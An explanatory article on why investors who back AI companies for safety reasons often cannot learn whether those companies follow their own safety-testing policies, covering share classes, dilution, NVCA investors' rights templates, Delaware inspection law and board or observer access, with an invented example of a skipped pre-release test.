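# Why safety-minded investors in AI startups may not know how safely those companies work

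## What does a startup investor hold, and what is there to know about safety?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems raise much of their early money by selling shares. Some buyers fear what those systems may do and hope that owning part of a company will let them watch its work and influence it. But a *safety-minded investor*, someone who buys a stake in an AI company at least partly to make its work safer, can hold valuable shares and still not know whether the company's staff follow its own safety rules.

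Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbot, listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) put the value of its outstanding shares at about $1.3 trillion at that day's close, so one ten-thousandth of them was worth about $130 million. An investor with that stake could read the prospectus (the disclosure document for a public share offering), as anyone can. But apart from any inspection rights the law gives shareholders, the stake gave the investor no access to the test records for the next Claude model. Investors in young private companies are usually worse off, because they have no prospectus to read.

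### Shares, rounds and boards

A startup raises money in rounds, creating new shares in each one and selling them at an agreed price. For example, a company with 8 million shares, all held by its founders, might sell 2 million new ones at $5 each. This raises $10 million and gives the investors 20 percent of the company. If it sells another 2.5 million shares at $20 a year later, the first investors still have their 2 million shares, but out of 12.5 million, so their stake falls to 16 percent. Financiers call this dilution. Most investors don't mind it much, since their holding has risen in value from $10 million to $40 million, but someone who invested to have a say in the company has more reason to mind.

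Dilution continues right up to a stock market listing. Anthropic and some existing holders sold 980 million shares, about 956 million of them new, at $83 each, which valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion including employee stock options, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic soars 34% to US$2 trillion valuation on Wall Street debut*. That implies about 18 billion shares in total. The new shares are about 5 percent of them, so someone who owned 1 percent of the company before the offering owned about 0.95 percent after it.

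Founders and employees usually hold common shares. Venture capital funds, which specialize in young companies, ask for preferred shares, which carry extra privileges. The main privilege is that preferred holders get paid first in a sale. If the invented company fails after its first round and a buyer pays $8 million for what is left, the investors who put in $10 million will normally take all of it. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) explains that preferred holders can often also elect a director and veto certain large decisions. They can lose these advantages in a "down round", when a startup runs short of money and has to raise more at a lower share price than before. The new investors may then insist that earlier ones swap their preferred shares for common, accept a smaller part of the company or accept a new board.

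In a funding round, a lead investor negotiates the price and terms, and most of the other investors accept them. According to figures Fan and Nguyen cite, the lead commonly buys 30 to 80 percent of the round and often takes a board seat. A wealthy individual who buys a few percent usually accepts the lead's terms too, unless the company wants that person's name or money badly enough to offer something extra.

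A startup's board of directors hires and fires the chief executive, approves the budget and decides whether to sell the company, while managers run it from day to day. Who controls the board varies widely. Fan and Nguyen cite a court case about the startup NetScaler, in which the venture firm Sequoia ended up with 60 percent of the company and the founder with 3 percent.

Anthropic is close to the reverse. Its seven co-founders together own about 10 percent of the company, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). But they hold a single Class F share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that contains its prospectus. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, elects a majority of the board through Class T stock,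 which has no claim on profits. The public gets Class A shares with one vote each. Those votes add up to 49.9 percent, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so the public could not outvote the founders even if every holder agreed.

Ownership and voting rights are also separate in other ways. Class N shares, which mostly belong to Anthropic's business partners, have the same economic rights as Class A shares but no vote except where the law requires one. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the contracts filed with the prospectus include two irrevocable proxies, which give the chief executive, Dario Amodei, the votes on shares owned by charities.

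An investor can own shares and vote them without knowing how safely the company works. Shareholders vote on the questions a company puts to them, which concern directors, mergers and the company's own rules. Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the founders' voting control before its listing, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Companies do not ordinarily ask shareholders whether a model is safe to release, and shareholders who did get such a vote would have to rely on whatever information the managers chose to send them. An investor's rights to see company information are separate from voting rights, and some come from statute and others from contract.

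Informal power over a company doesn't necessarily tell investors how safely it works either. *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important* (2024), a research proposal, argues that nobody has established how much influence investors have over the leading AI companies. One reader replied with the case of Microsoft, which the reader understood to have had no formal control over OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, when OpenAI's board fired chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. Microsoft could, however, threaten to hire OpenAI's staff, and within days it announced that Altman would join it. An investor with that much leverage may still not have seen the company's test results.

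### Who puts the money in

The best-known safety-minded investors are Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk, a former OpenAI director, fears that AI could wipe out life on Earth. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic* lists Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, as early funders of Anthropic.

Safety-minded investors own shares in these startups alongside ordinary venture funds, which invest other people's money and owe those people a return. Adekoya (2025), a literature review covering Sequoia, Kleiner Perkins, Founders Fund and Andreessen Horowitz, concludes that few venture firms have an explicit public policy on AI safety. AI startups rose from 16 percent of Sequoia's new deals to about 60 percent in 2023. The review is a short fellowship paper, and a fund with no published policy may still ask hard questions in private, so it is weak evidence of how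 much funds ask about safety. It is clearer that a fund has much more reason to ask when the answer could change what its shares are worth.

Strategic investors are companies that buy a stake because they also want to do business with the startup. In AI these are mostly chipmakers and cloud providers, which rent out computing power. In April 2026, Google committed up to $40 billion more to Anthropic, $10 billion immediately and the rest dependent on milestones (Nolan, 2026). Microsoft had committed $5 billion and Nvidia $10 billion the year before. Seven such companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the listing, Khaleej Times reported.

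Google and Amazon hold Anthropic's non-voting Class N shares, on the commentator thezvi's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. They very likely know more about Anthropic than most people with votes do. Staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition regulator, examined the big cloud companies' deals with Anthropic and OpenAI in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). According to the FTC's summary, the cloud companies obtained "consultation, control, and exclusivity rights" through their investments. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs notes that the partners also shared "key resources and information".

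It is unclear whether any of that information concerned safety. All three cloud companies also build their own AI models, as the FTC points out, so a startup has good reason to keep technical details from them. A supplier that earns more when the startup trains more also has less incentive to ask it to stop and run another test.

All these backers are mostly investing in *capability-focused startups*, young companies whose main work is making AI systems more powerful, whatever they say about safety. The term describes where a company's effort goes, not whether its people are sincere, and a company that does serious safety work can still fit. Anthropic fit throughout its years as a startup. It published safety research, and its charter commits it to "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", but it also depended on selling increasingly powerful models, and thezvi reads the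 core business plan in its prospectus as "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI.

Safe Superintelligence Inc., which raised $1 billion from Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia, is harder to classify. Adekoya counts it as a safety-oriented venture and quotes its mission as "to safely develop superintelligence". That wording makes superintelligence the product, so the company belongs in the category too, though someone who thinks safety and capability research are inseparable at that level would disagree.

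### What an investor would need to know

An investor needs quite specific facts to judge a company's *safety practice*. The term means what the company does to find and limit the dangers of its systems, as distinct from what it has promised.

An investor can start with the results of dangerous-capability tests, which check whether a model can, for example, help a novice make a pathogen or break into a computer network unaided. A low score can mean that the model can't do the task or that the testers didn't try very hard to get it to. Trying hard involves giving the model tools and many attempts, sometimes training it further on the task, and paying experts in the field for their time. An investor can't tell from the score how much of this was done, so they also need an account of the testing.

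Many of the larger developers have published a policy that sets out which tests they will run and what safeguards they will add if the results are bad. It is useful to know where a company has departed from its policy, including which tests it did not run, which thresholds it changed, and who approved those decisions. Incidents matter for a similar reason. Near misses, in which somebody happened to prevent the harm, may matter more because they usually leave no trace outside the company.

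Security partly means preventing theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. The period before release also matters, because employees may work with a new model for weeks or months before the public sees it. A test scheduled for the release date comes too late to protect anyone during that time.

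Compute, the processing time on specialized chips, is scarce in any AI company, so safety teams compete with other teams for it. The share that safety teams get is therefore better evidence of the company's priorities than a mission statement, and so is the number of people on those teams. The staff who run safety tests also tend to be the first to know when something is wrong, so an investor would want to know whether any of them objected to a decision and how their managers responded.

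A private company's report to its investors is typically a short letter with accounts attached, covering revenue, spending, cash, hiring and product news. These usual contents overlap little with the list above. Some letters may go further, but companies keep them confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell how often.

| What the investor would need | Who inside holds it | Would an ordinary investor report contain it? |
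|---|---|---|
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | The evaluation team | Seldom; at most a sentence that testing took place |
| How hard the testers tried | The individual testers, in logs and notes | No |
| Departures from the published policy | Whoever approved the exception; policy and legal staff | No, unless the matter is already public |
| Incidents and near misses | Engineers on call, security staff, lawyers | Incidents that cost money or customers; near misses, no |
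| Security | The head of security | Perhaps a certificate or a known breach; open weaknesses, no |
| Use of models inside the company before release | Research and engineering leads; access logs | No, or only as good news about productivity |
| Compute and staff given to safety | Finance, and the managers who allocate chips | Company totals; rarely the safety share |
| Staff objections | The objectors, their managers, human resources | No, though a senior departure may appear |

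The middle column is as much of a problem for an investor as the right-hand one. The facts are spread among many people, several of whom have no routine reason to talk to each other, and a chief executive may well not know them all. Some companies try to bring the facts together near the top. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members at the time of the October 2026 filing were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Shareholders do not attend the committee's meetings.

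### An accurate report and a skipped test

Larkfield, an invented company, has a published policy of releasing no model until outside biologists have spent five days trying to get dangerous help from it. A safety-minded investor owns 2 percent of the shares. Larkfield plans to release a new model on 28 May and has booked the biologists for the week before.

Early in May, the contractor that supplies the biologists postpones the five-day trial by a month. A large customer is waiting for the model. The head of evaluations instead runs an automated set of biology questions, which takes an afternoon, and writes a memo telling the head of product that the trial has not happened. With nothing else scheduled before the release, the head of product releases the model on 14 May.

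In July the investor receives the second-quarter report. Revenue was $41 million, up from $33 million the quarter before. Spending was $93 million, so cash fell from $362 million to $310 million, enough for almost six more quarters at that rate. Staff grew from 240 to 268. The "Product" section has one sentence: the new model reached customers on 14 May, two weeks ahead of plan.

Every figure in the report is correct. An accountant could check it against the ledgers and bank statements and find nothing missing, because a quarterly financial report has no line for a biology trial. The only sign of the skipped test is the early release date, which looks like good news. An investor who knew when the biologists had been due might wonder about that date, but the report doesn't include the testing schedule either.

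To find out, the investor would have to ask whether Larkfield ran every test in the policy on the version that customers received and, if not, who approved the exception. Larkfield might not have to answer. The investor could be unaware of a skipped test even if nobody at Larkfield lied, because the finance chief wrote the report from the accounts and the memo went to the head of product.

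## What must a company tell its investors, and what may it withhold?

Whether Larkfield must answer its investor depends on the investor's *information rights*. These are rights to receive or inspect company information, and they come from the investment contract or the corporation law of the state where Larkfield is incorporated.

In US venture deals, the contract is usually an investors' rights agreement. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the trade body for American venture funds, publishes a free template written by a group of venture capital lawyers. The current version, *Investors’ Rights Agreement* (2025), has blanks for the numbers and square brackets around optional clauses, so two companies can start from it and end up with quite different terms.

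NVCA's *Model Legal Documents* describes the association's templates as "industry-embraced". The law firm Stradley Ronon says that early-stage deals typically use standard forms to save time and money, but that some don't, and that later deals are more likely to depart from the forms. The templates are therefore a good guide to what a young startup owes its investors, but a weaker one to what OpenAI or Anthropic promised in their multibillion-dollar rounds.

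### The reports a major investor gets

Under the template, the company owes regular reports only to *major investors*, shareholders who hold more than a number of shares set in the contract. The drafters advise setting this threshold high enough to spare the company burdensome disclosure but low enough that information reaches the investors who "really need it". Morrison Foerster's *Common Provisions in Venture Capital Term Sheets* explains that a threshold lets the company share detailed information with a handful of investors instead of every preferred shareholder.

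An investor can count shares held by its affiliates, such as another fund under the same manager, toward the threshold, but friends who each bought a few shares can't combine theirs to reach it.

| What the company sends | When | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Annual balance sheet, income statement, cash flow statement and statement of stockholders' equity | Within 180 days of the end of the year | Major investors |
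| The main quarterly accounts, unaudited | Within 45 days of the end of the quarter | Major investors |
| Monthly accounts, unaudited (optional) | Within 30 days of the end of the month | Major investors |
| Annual budget and business plan, once the board has approved them | As soon as practicable | Major investors |
| Number of shares and options of each kind | Within 45 days of the end of the quarter | Major investors |
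| The same share count, on request | Within 15 days, at most once a quarter | Smaller investors who signed the agreement |

No item in the table concerns safety. The business plan comes closest, because a company might include its planned spending on outside testers, but the template specifies only that the plan contain monthly financial statements.

Even if the reports covered tests, they could arrive months after a model's release. Larkfield released its new model on 14 May. Under the template, it would have until 14 August to send its accounts for that quarter, three months after customers started using the model.

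Several of the agreement's *covenants*, which are enforceable promises to do or not do something, concern the company's conduct rather than just its accounts. An optional one on bribery requires the company to answer investors' questions about its compliance with anti-corruption law and to notify them promptly of any enforcement action. Another, on cybersecurity, gives the company 180 days to make reasonable efforts to identify its trade secrets and other sensitive data, restrict access to them, assess the risks and train its staff. An AI model's weights would presumably count as a trade secret, so this covers part of what a safety-minded investor wants to know about. But the company doesn't have to show investors the risk assessment.

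The template also lists policies that the company should put before its board within 60 to 180 days of the deal. They cover cash management, general conduct, harassment, diversity, executive hiring, bribery and cybersecurity. The drafters tell the parties to adapt the list to the business, so an AI company could add a testing policy, but the standard list does not include one.

Under another optional clause, any investor, however small, can write to the company and receive a signed checklist within 20 business days on whether the shares qualify for a tax break. One item is whether the company's gross assets were below a limit, now $75 million, when it issued the shares. Larkfield's investor could therefore get a signed answer about the company's assets but have no right to one about the biology trial.

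### Inspection and confidentiality

To monitor their investment, major investors also have the right to visit the company's premises, examine its books and records, and discuss its affairs with its officers, at their own expense and during business hours. This inspection right is the most useful clause for a safety-minded investor, because "records" could include a test log.

The exceptions greatly limit what the company must disclose. It doesn't have to create new information. It can also refuse access to anything it "reasonably and in good faith" considers a trade secret or confidential, and to anything whose disclosure would compromise its legal privilege.

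Suppose Larkfield's investor qualifies as a major investor and asks for the memo from the head of evaluations. The memo already exists, so Larkfield can't refuse by saying it would have to write one. But the memo describes how the company tests for biological danger, and Larkfield could honestly call that confidential. If the investor instead asks how hard the testers tried to get dangerous answers out of the model, and nobody wrote that down, Larkfield can decline to find out.

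The company chooses which confidential information to share with investors, and it will find good news easier to share. Companies do share confidential plans with their backers, and a company's lawyer might fairly argue that the confidentiality exception can't be as broad as it looks. Investors promise in the same agreement to keep the company's confidential information secret, which would be pointless if they never received any.

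An investor who receives confidential information may use it only to monitor the investment or make decisions about it. They can share it with lawyers, accountants, consultants and other professionals whose help they need for that purpose, so they could hire a biologist to read a test report. They can't give it to a journalist or use it to warn the company's customers. The exception for official disclosures covers only those the law requires. Other laws may protect some reports to regulators, but an investor would want legal advice before relying on those laws.

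All these rights to reports and inspection typically end just before the company goes public, or when it is sold or liquidated, according to Nixon Peabody's *NVCA Investor Rights Agreement*. The template's drafters explain that after a registered public offering, a company has to limit what it tells investors to what it files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. If Anthropic's early backers had rights like these, they lost them when the company listed and now read the same filings as everyone else.

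### What happens to a 1 percent stake

A small investor may lose these rights long before a listing because the company has grown. For example, an investor might buy 100,000 shares in a startup that has 10 million, under a deal that sets the major-investor threshold at 100,000 shares. The startup then holds four more funding rounds, each time issuing enough new shares to make up 20 percent of the enlarged company. Each round multiplies every existing holder's percentage by 0.8.

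| | Total shares | Investor's shares | Investor's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| At purchase | 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 1.00% |
| After one more round | 12,500,000 | 100,000 | 0.80% |
| After two | 15,625,000 | 100,000 | 0.64% |
| After three | 19,531,250 | 100,000 | 0.51% |
| After four | 24,414,063 | 100,000 | 0.41% |

The investor still has 100,000 shares and is still a major investor. If the contract had set the threshold at 1 percent of the company, the investor would have lost that status in the first of the four rounds. The template's share-count threshold therefore helps early backers, and it adjusts automatically if the company splits its shares.

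But the company and other investors can raise the threshold. Companies often replace the agreement with an amended version when new investors come in. Under the template, the company and the holders of a majority of the major investors' shares can together change the reporting and inspection clauses and any others that apply to major investors. The change binds everyone, including those who voted against it. In the example, the buyers in the four later rounds own 14.4 million shares, or 59 percent of the company. If they are all major investors, they can outvote all earlier investors and, with the company's agreement, raise the threshold to, say, 250,000 shares. The 0.41 percent holder would then get only a share count on request.

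The template gives a minority of investors some protection. An amendment must treat all investors "in the same fashion" unless those affected agree otherwise. A higher threshold probably meets this requirement, because it formally applies to everyone even though it hurts only the smaller holders. The company must also promptly notify anyone who loses rights without consenting, but failing to do so doesn't invalidate the amendment.

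While the data-analysis company Palantir was still private, an early investor, KT4 Partners, asked it for information under their investors' rights agreement. An amendment to the agreement then removed the rights KT4 was trying to use, so KT4 sued for the records under Delaware's inspection statute instead.

An investor can resist dilution by buying more shares. The template gives major investors a right to buy enough of each new round to keep their percentage. In the example, that would mean buying about 49,000 shares in the fourth round for almost $2 million, at $40 each. The sums in AI can be far larger. Anthropic was raising more than $20 billion in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026), and keeping a 1 percent stake through a round of that size costs at least $200 million. Investors also can't always rely on the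 right, because the template's drafters note that investors often waive it in practice and negotiate over who gets the new shares.

### Who gets less than a major investor

In the agreement, "investors" means only those who signed it or later joined it, so the term excludes some people with money in the startup.

Someone with a convertible instrument, such as a loan that turns into shares at a later round, often has no shares yet and usually gets reports only if its terms require them. When it converts, they can sign the investors' rights agreement, and whether they become a major investor depends on how many shares they receive. Startups tend to use convertibles early on, so an early backer may have fewer information rights than a fund that invested a year later.

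A *special-purpose vehicle* pools several people's money to hold one stake, so they are not shareholders themselves. Suppose 20 people put $250,000 each into one. The vehicle signs the agreement, and its $5 million stake may well make it a major investor. Under the template, its manager may share the company's confidential information with the 20 members but doesn't have to. Pooling can still be worthwhile for people whose separate stakes would each fall below the threshold, provided the manager is willing to ask about safety and report back.

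*Non-voting shares*, such as Anthropic's Class N stock, don't automatically carry fewer information rights, because the template's threshold is based on the number of shares held, not votes. A fund with a large block of non-voting preferred shares could qualify. Someone who bought non-voting common shares from a former employee probably wouldn't, because the basic version of the threshold includes only shares that come from preferred stock. The buyer also may never have signed the agreement. Holders without votes have less leverage when asking for something the contract doesn't require, because managers don't need their support to elect directors.

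### Delaware's inspection law

The template assumes that the company is a Delaware corporation. As Mancero explains to startup founders in *Founder Cheatsheet*, Delaware law gives shareholders a right, separate from any contract, to inspect a company's books and records. The right comes from section 220 of the state's General Corporation Law.

A shareholder who wants to inspect a company's books and records sends the company a written demand, under oath, that states a purpose. Goodwin's *What Are Books and Records* (2025) explains that the purpose must be "proper", meaning reasonably related to the person's interest as a shareholder. The company has five business days to respond, after which the shareholder can sue in the Delaware Court of Chancery.

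Shareholders most often want to investigate possible wrongdoing by the company or its executives, according to Kennedys' *Books and Records Disputes in Delaware Will Look a Little Different Now*, and some want to value their shares. A safety-minded investor would therefore be safer writing that a skipped biology trial exposes Larkfield to lawsuits, or that the directors may have failed to oversee the company's testing, than citing only danger to the public. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025) concludes from two recent decisions that stating a proper purpose for such a demand is still "a low bar". In one of them, from July 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court revived a case that the lower court had dismissed.

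Getting useful documents has become harder. Section 220 used to leave "books and records" undefined. Shareholders originally got formal documents such as board minutes, but the courts gradually added emails and text messages, according to Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025). In the Palantir dispute, the Delaware Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that shareholders could inspect emails if formal records weren't enough for their purpose (Perkins Coie, 2025).

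Delaware's legislature reversed much of this in March 2025. Mayer Brown's *Delaware Law Alert* (2025) explains that the new version also governs earlier events, except where a shareholder had already made a demand or sued by 17 February 2025. "Books and records" now means a list of formal documents. Mondaq's *Delaware’s New DGCL Section 220 Amendments* gives most of the list:

- the bylaws
- minutes of shareholder meetings and communications to shareholders, both for the past three years
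- annual financial statements
- the names of directors and officers
- the minutes and materials of the board and its committees

The shareholder must describe the records they want "with reasonable particularity", and the company can black out passages that don't specifically relate to the shareholder's stated purpose.

A shareholder can still ask for emails and other records outside the list but must meet a much stricter test. The shareholder must show a compelling need and prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the extra records are necessary and essential to the purpose (Zeberkiewicz and Mammarella, 2025; Zeberkiewicz helped draft the amendments).

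Board and committee materials are the most useful items on the list for a safety-minded investor. If Larkfield's managers had told the board about the cancelled trial in a board paper, the investor might obtain it with some passages blacked out. But the memo went to the head of product, so it isn't on the list. To get it, the investor would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that they needed it, even though they had never seen it and probably didn't know it existed. The rule also gives managers a small reason to keep awkward safety papers away from the board.

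Most investors in private companies can't try this if they signed the template as written, because it has every investor give up section 220 rights until the public offering. The drafters argue that major investors already have reports and inspection rights under the contract, while smaller ones mainly need to know how much of the company they own. That makes sense for someone who cares only about the value of the stake, but it leaves a small safety-minded investor without a legal right to see board papers. The drafters warn that a waiver doesn't work if it appears only in the company's charter or bylaws, so the place to look for it is the agreement investors are asked to sign.

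The waiver and the contractual rights both lapse at the public offering. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, so its shareholders, including people who bought a few shares on Nasdaq and never signed a waiver, can now make section 220 demands.

### Investors who also back rivals

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep information from investors, most obviously that an investor may also own part of a competitor. OpenAI's practice became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against it. Musk claimed that OpenAI had barred its investors from funding rivals such as his company xAI. *Sam Altman Calls Musk's Claim Of Ban On Rivals 'False'* (Foretek, 2025) reports that Altman denied this in a February 2025 declaration, saying he had never told investors they would be shut out of OpenAI if they backed xAI.

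MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sequoia Capital is Reportedly Joining Anthropic’s Latest Funding Round* reports sworn testimony by Altman that investors with continuing access to OpenAI's sensitive information would lose it if they made "non-passive" investments in competitors. Altman called this an industry standard. By his account, OpenAI didn't forbid such investments, and purely passive ones didn't affect an investor's access.

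The condition matters more now that some funds own shares in several leading AI companies. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that Sequoia and Altimeter, both OpenAI investors, were expected to join Anthropic's funding round, and said such overlaps were once taboo. Sequoia had also backed xAI. It is unclear whether Sequoia had access to confidential OpenAI information that it could lose.

The NVCA template is fairly lenient toward funds that also invest in a company's rivals. It lets a company deny reports and inspection to a "competitor", but the definition excludes a financial firm that owns less than 20 percent of a rival and has no right to choose its directors. Under these terms, a fund with 5 percent of Anthropic and no board seat could keep its information rights at OpenAI. Morrison Foerster is stricter and treats an investment in a competitor as reason enough for caution.

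The template's exemption covers investment firms and pooled vehicles, not individuals. A wealthy person who invests directly and also helps run a rival lab would have a weaker claim to it than a venture fund with the same holdings. Safety-minded investors may have a good reason to hold stakes in several labs, because they would learn much more from comparing three companies' test reports than from reading one. But each company then has a reason to withhold its reports from them, because they also own stakes in its rivals.

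Some secrecy also makes the world safer. A full report on how testers got a model to help with a pathogen could help someone else do the same, and a list of unfixed security weaknesses would help a thief. A safety-minded investor might well want the company to withhold both from most shareholders. These dangers are a much weaker reason for refusing to tell shareholders whether a promised test took place.

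### Foreign investors

Foreign investors face a further limit. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign stakes in American companies for risks to national security. It can review even a small stake if the investor gets access to "material non-public technical information", a place on the board as a director or observer, or a part in decisions about critical technology. Companies often want to avoid such a review, so the NVCA template has an optional clause that denies foreign investors this technical information even if they would otherwise have full information rights.

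The rule doesn't restrict financial information. The template acknowledges that it may be unclear what counts as technical, and suggests that in some cases the contract should limit a foreign investor to financial reports. NVCA's *Management Rights Letter* (2020), a template for giving one investor additional rights, warns that even letting a foreign investor inspect premises, operating budgets and business plans might reveal enough to trigger a review. It also predicts that foreign investors will dislike being limited to financial information, and recommends the limit mainly for deals where broader access might make a CFIUS filing compulsory.

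A safety-minded investor from Britain or Japan could therefore receive Larkfield's accounts every quarter but have no access to its test results, even if its managers wanted to share them. Lawyers might disagree about whether the result of a biology trial legally counts as technical information, and a startup in the middle of a funding round has little reason to find out.

### What cloud companies get

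AI companies sometimes share secrets with investors that compete with them. The cloud companies that invested in OpenAI and Anthropic would very likely count as competitors under the template, because they have their own models, but they obtained far more information than an ordinary major investor does.

According to the FTC staff report of January 2025, the partnerships gave the cloud companies access to intellectual property related to the developers' most advanced models, along with data on the models' performance, the developers' finances and their need for computing infrastructure. Some agreements let the partners place engineers inside each other's companies. Others provided for sharing training data or designing chips together. FTC staff warned that the cloud companies might use what they learned to develop competing products.

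The three partnerships that the FTC examined had different terms, and the agency combined or anonymized some details to protect trade secrets, so outsiders can't always tell which company got what. The main findings are as of September 2024. The FTC's description of the shared information has no heading for safety testing. Performance data might still reveal something about danger, since a model that is very good at finding software bugs may also be good at breaking into computers. An engineer inside a lab is also likely to hear about a cancelled test sooner than a shareholder who reads the quarterly accounts.

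According to public reports, Microsoft invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon and Google invested $8 billion and $2.55 billion in Anthropic. The cloud companies also supplied discounted computing power, which the developers needed large amounts of to train and run their models. In return, the cloud companies could ask for engineers on site and model data. A safety-minded investor with 0.41 percent of the shares and no data centers has much less to offer in a negotiation.

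## What does a board seat or an observer's place add?

An investor with more money to offer can ask for a board seat, as lead investors often do. One who doesn't get a seat may be able to send a *board observer*, who attends meetings and receives the board's papers but can't vote. Directors and observers usually see much more than a shareholder who gets only quarterly accounts, but they may still not find out that the company skipped a safety test.

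### What a director may see

Suppose a venture fund owns 20 percent of Larkfield and has a contractual right to appoint one of its five directors. If that director asks for the memo about the biology trial, Larkfield has much less room to refuse than if a shareholder asked. Section 220(d) of Delaware's corporation law lets directors inspect the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to their position. Checking whether managers followed the company's testing policy would very likely qualify. Manwaring (2016), in *When May a Director Inspect the Company's Books and Records?*, describes the access of a director with such a purpose as "virtually unfettered" and at least equal to other board members' access.

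The other directors can't simply withhold information from a colleague they find awkward. When the startup FairXchange received a surprise offer, its board shut a fund's director out of the discussions and then approved a sale that he opposed, according to *Attorney-Client Privilege* (2023). The fund later went to court over the value of its shares, and FairXchange tried to withhold its lawyers' communications dating from the director's time on the board. In *Hyde Park Venture Partners Fund III, L.P. v. FairXchange, LLC* (2023), the Delaware Court of Chancery judge J. Travis Laster ordered the company to produce them.

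Under the ruling, a company can still keep legal advice from a director and the investor behind the seat in some circumstances. Troutman Pepper's *Preserving the Corporate Attorney-Client Privilege as Against Investors* (2023) explains that the parties can agree to this by contract, or the board can form a special committee without the director. The company can also withhold advice once it and the director are so openly in conflict that the director can't reasonably expect to share its lawyers. Larkfield's board could therefore form a committee to take legal advice on the skipped trial without the fund's director, but it would have to do so formally.

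A director also has duties that an ordinary shareholder doesn't. Even a director chosen by a single fund owes those duties to the company and all its shareholders, as Weil's *Representing a Portfolio Company* explains. Laster and Zeberkiewicz (2014) cite a Delaware decision that a director may breach these duties by improperly favoring preferred shareholders over common ones.

This limits what a safety-minded investor can expect of its director. The director can't vote to delay Larkfield's model simply because the fund is afraid of AI. They can cite the risk of lawsuits or lost customers instead, and that argument will often lead to the same vote. But the argument doesn't work when a delay would protect the public and only hurt the company. In that case, directors of a *public benefit corporation* have more room to vote for a delay, because the law requires them to balance profit against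 a stated public purpose.

### Telling the fund

An investor gains little from what a director learns if the director has to keep it secret. Delaware courts have not set clear rules on this, but Torys' *Conditions for information sharing between directors and nominating shareholders* (2024) identifies two situations in which a director may share confidential information with the shareholder who nominated them. In the first, the shareholder has a contractual right to designate a director, or enough votes to do so. In the second, the director also has a controlling or fiduciary role at the shareholder, as a fund's managing partner might.

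The limits became clearer in a dispute at Illumina, a maker of gene-sequencing machines. Funds belonging to the investor Carl Icahn nominated one of their employees, who won a seat on Illumina's board. The new director gave the funds confidential and privileged papers, which they used to draft a lawsuit against current and former directors. The Court of Chancery ruled in January 2024 that he was not entitled to share them, and the Delaware Supreme Court refused to hear an early appeal, according to *The Limits on Sharing Confidential Information with Activists*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

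The Icahn funds had nominated the director but had no right to appoint him. He had also agreed to follow Illumina's code of conduct, which barred him from giving confidential information to third parties (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Information-Sharing Between Activists and Their Director Nominees*, 2024). A safety-minded investor who helps a sympathetic candidate win an election therefore can't count on hearing what that person learns.

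Larkfield's fund is in a better position because its contract gives it the seat. In a case decided before *Hyde Park*, Laster wrote that such a shareholder is "generally entitled to the same information as the director". California Corporate & Securities Law's *Must Designated Directors Keep A Secret?* (2013) notes that this view seems to conflict with a 1993 ruling by another Delaware judge. An investor who wants to avoid the argument can have the contract state what the director may pass on.

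The fund's partners can use the memo to press Larkfield's managers or to decide against buying more shares, but they usually have to keep it confidential. A wealthy person who invested in the fund because of its interest in safety may therefore never hear about the memo.

In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company portrayed Shivon Zilis, a former director, as an ally who did Musk's bidding from inside. Musk donated $38 million to OpenAI in its early years and left its board in 2018, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Zilis, who now works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, served on the board later. When asked whether passing information to Musk was part of her job as a director, she said "Certainly not", according to California Insider's *Musk companion, former OpenAI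 board member Shivon Zilis testifies in OpenAI trial* (2026).

### What an observer gets

An observer's rights come only from a contract. An optional clause in the NVCA template requires the company to invite an investor's observer to all board meetings and to send the observer the same notices, minutes and other materials as the directors.

The company may withhold papers from the observer or ask them to leave a meeting if their access could endanger legal privilege, reveal trade secrets or create a conflict of interest, or if the investor is a competitor. These exceptions could cover many of the discussions a safety-minded investor would most like to hear. After a serious incident, the company's lawyers will probably be advising the board, and the company may regard its methods for testing a model as trade secrets.

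By default, observers have no fiduciary duties to shareholders. A US federal appeals court relied partly on this in *Obasi Investment v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals* (2019), when it decided that two observers were not liable as directors for a misleading offering document. Under the NVCA template, though, an observer must agree to keep what they learn confidential and to treat it as a fiduciary would.

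| | Director chosen by an investor | Board observer |
|---|---|---|
| Where the rights come from | Corporation law and the contract | The contract |
| Vote | Yes | No |
| Whose interests they must serve | Those of the company and all its shareholders | Usually the investor's, within the limits of the contract |
| Inspecting records between meetings | Yes, for a purpose related to being a director | Only if the contract allows it |
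| When the company can exclude them | In limited cases, such as through a special committee | Whenever an exception in the contract applies |
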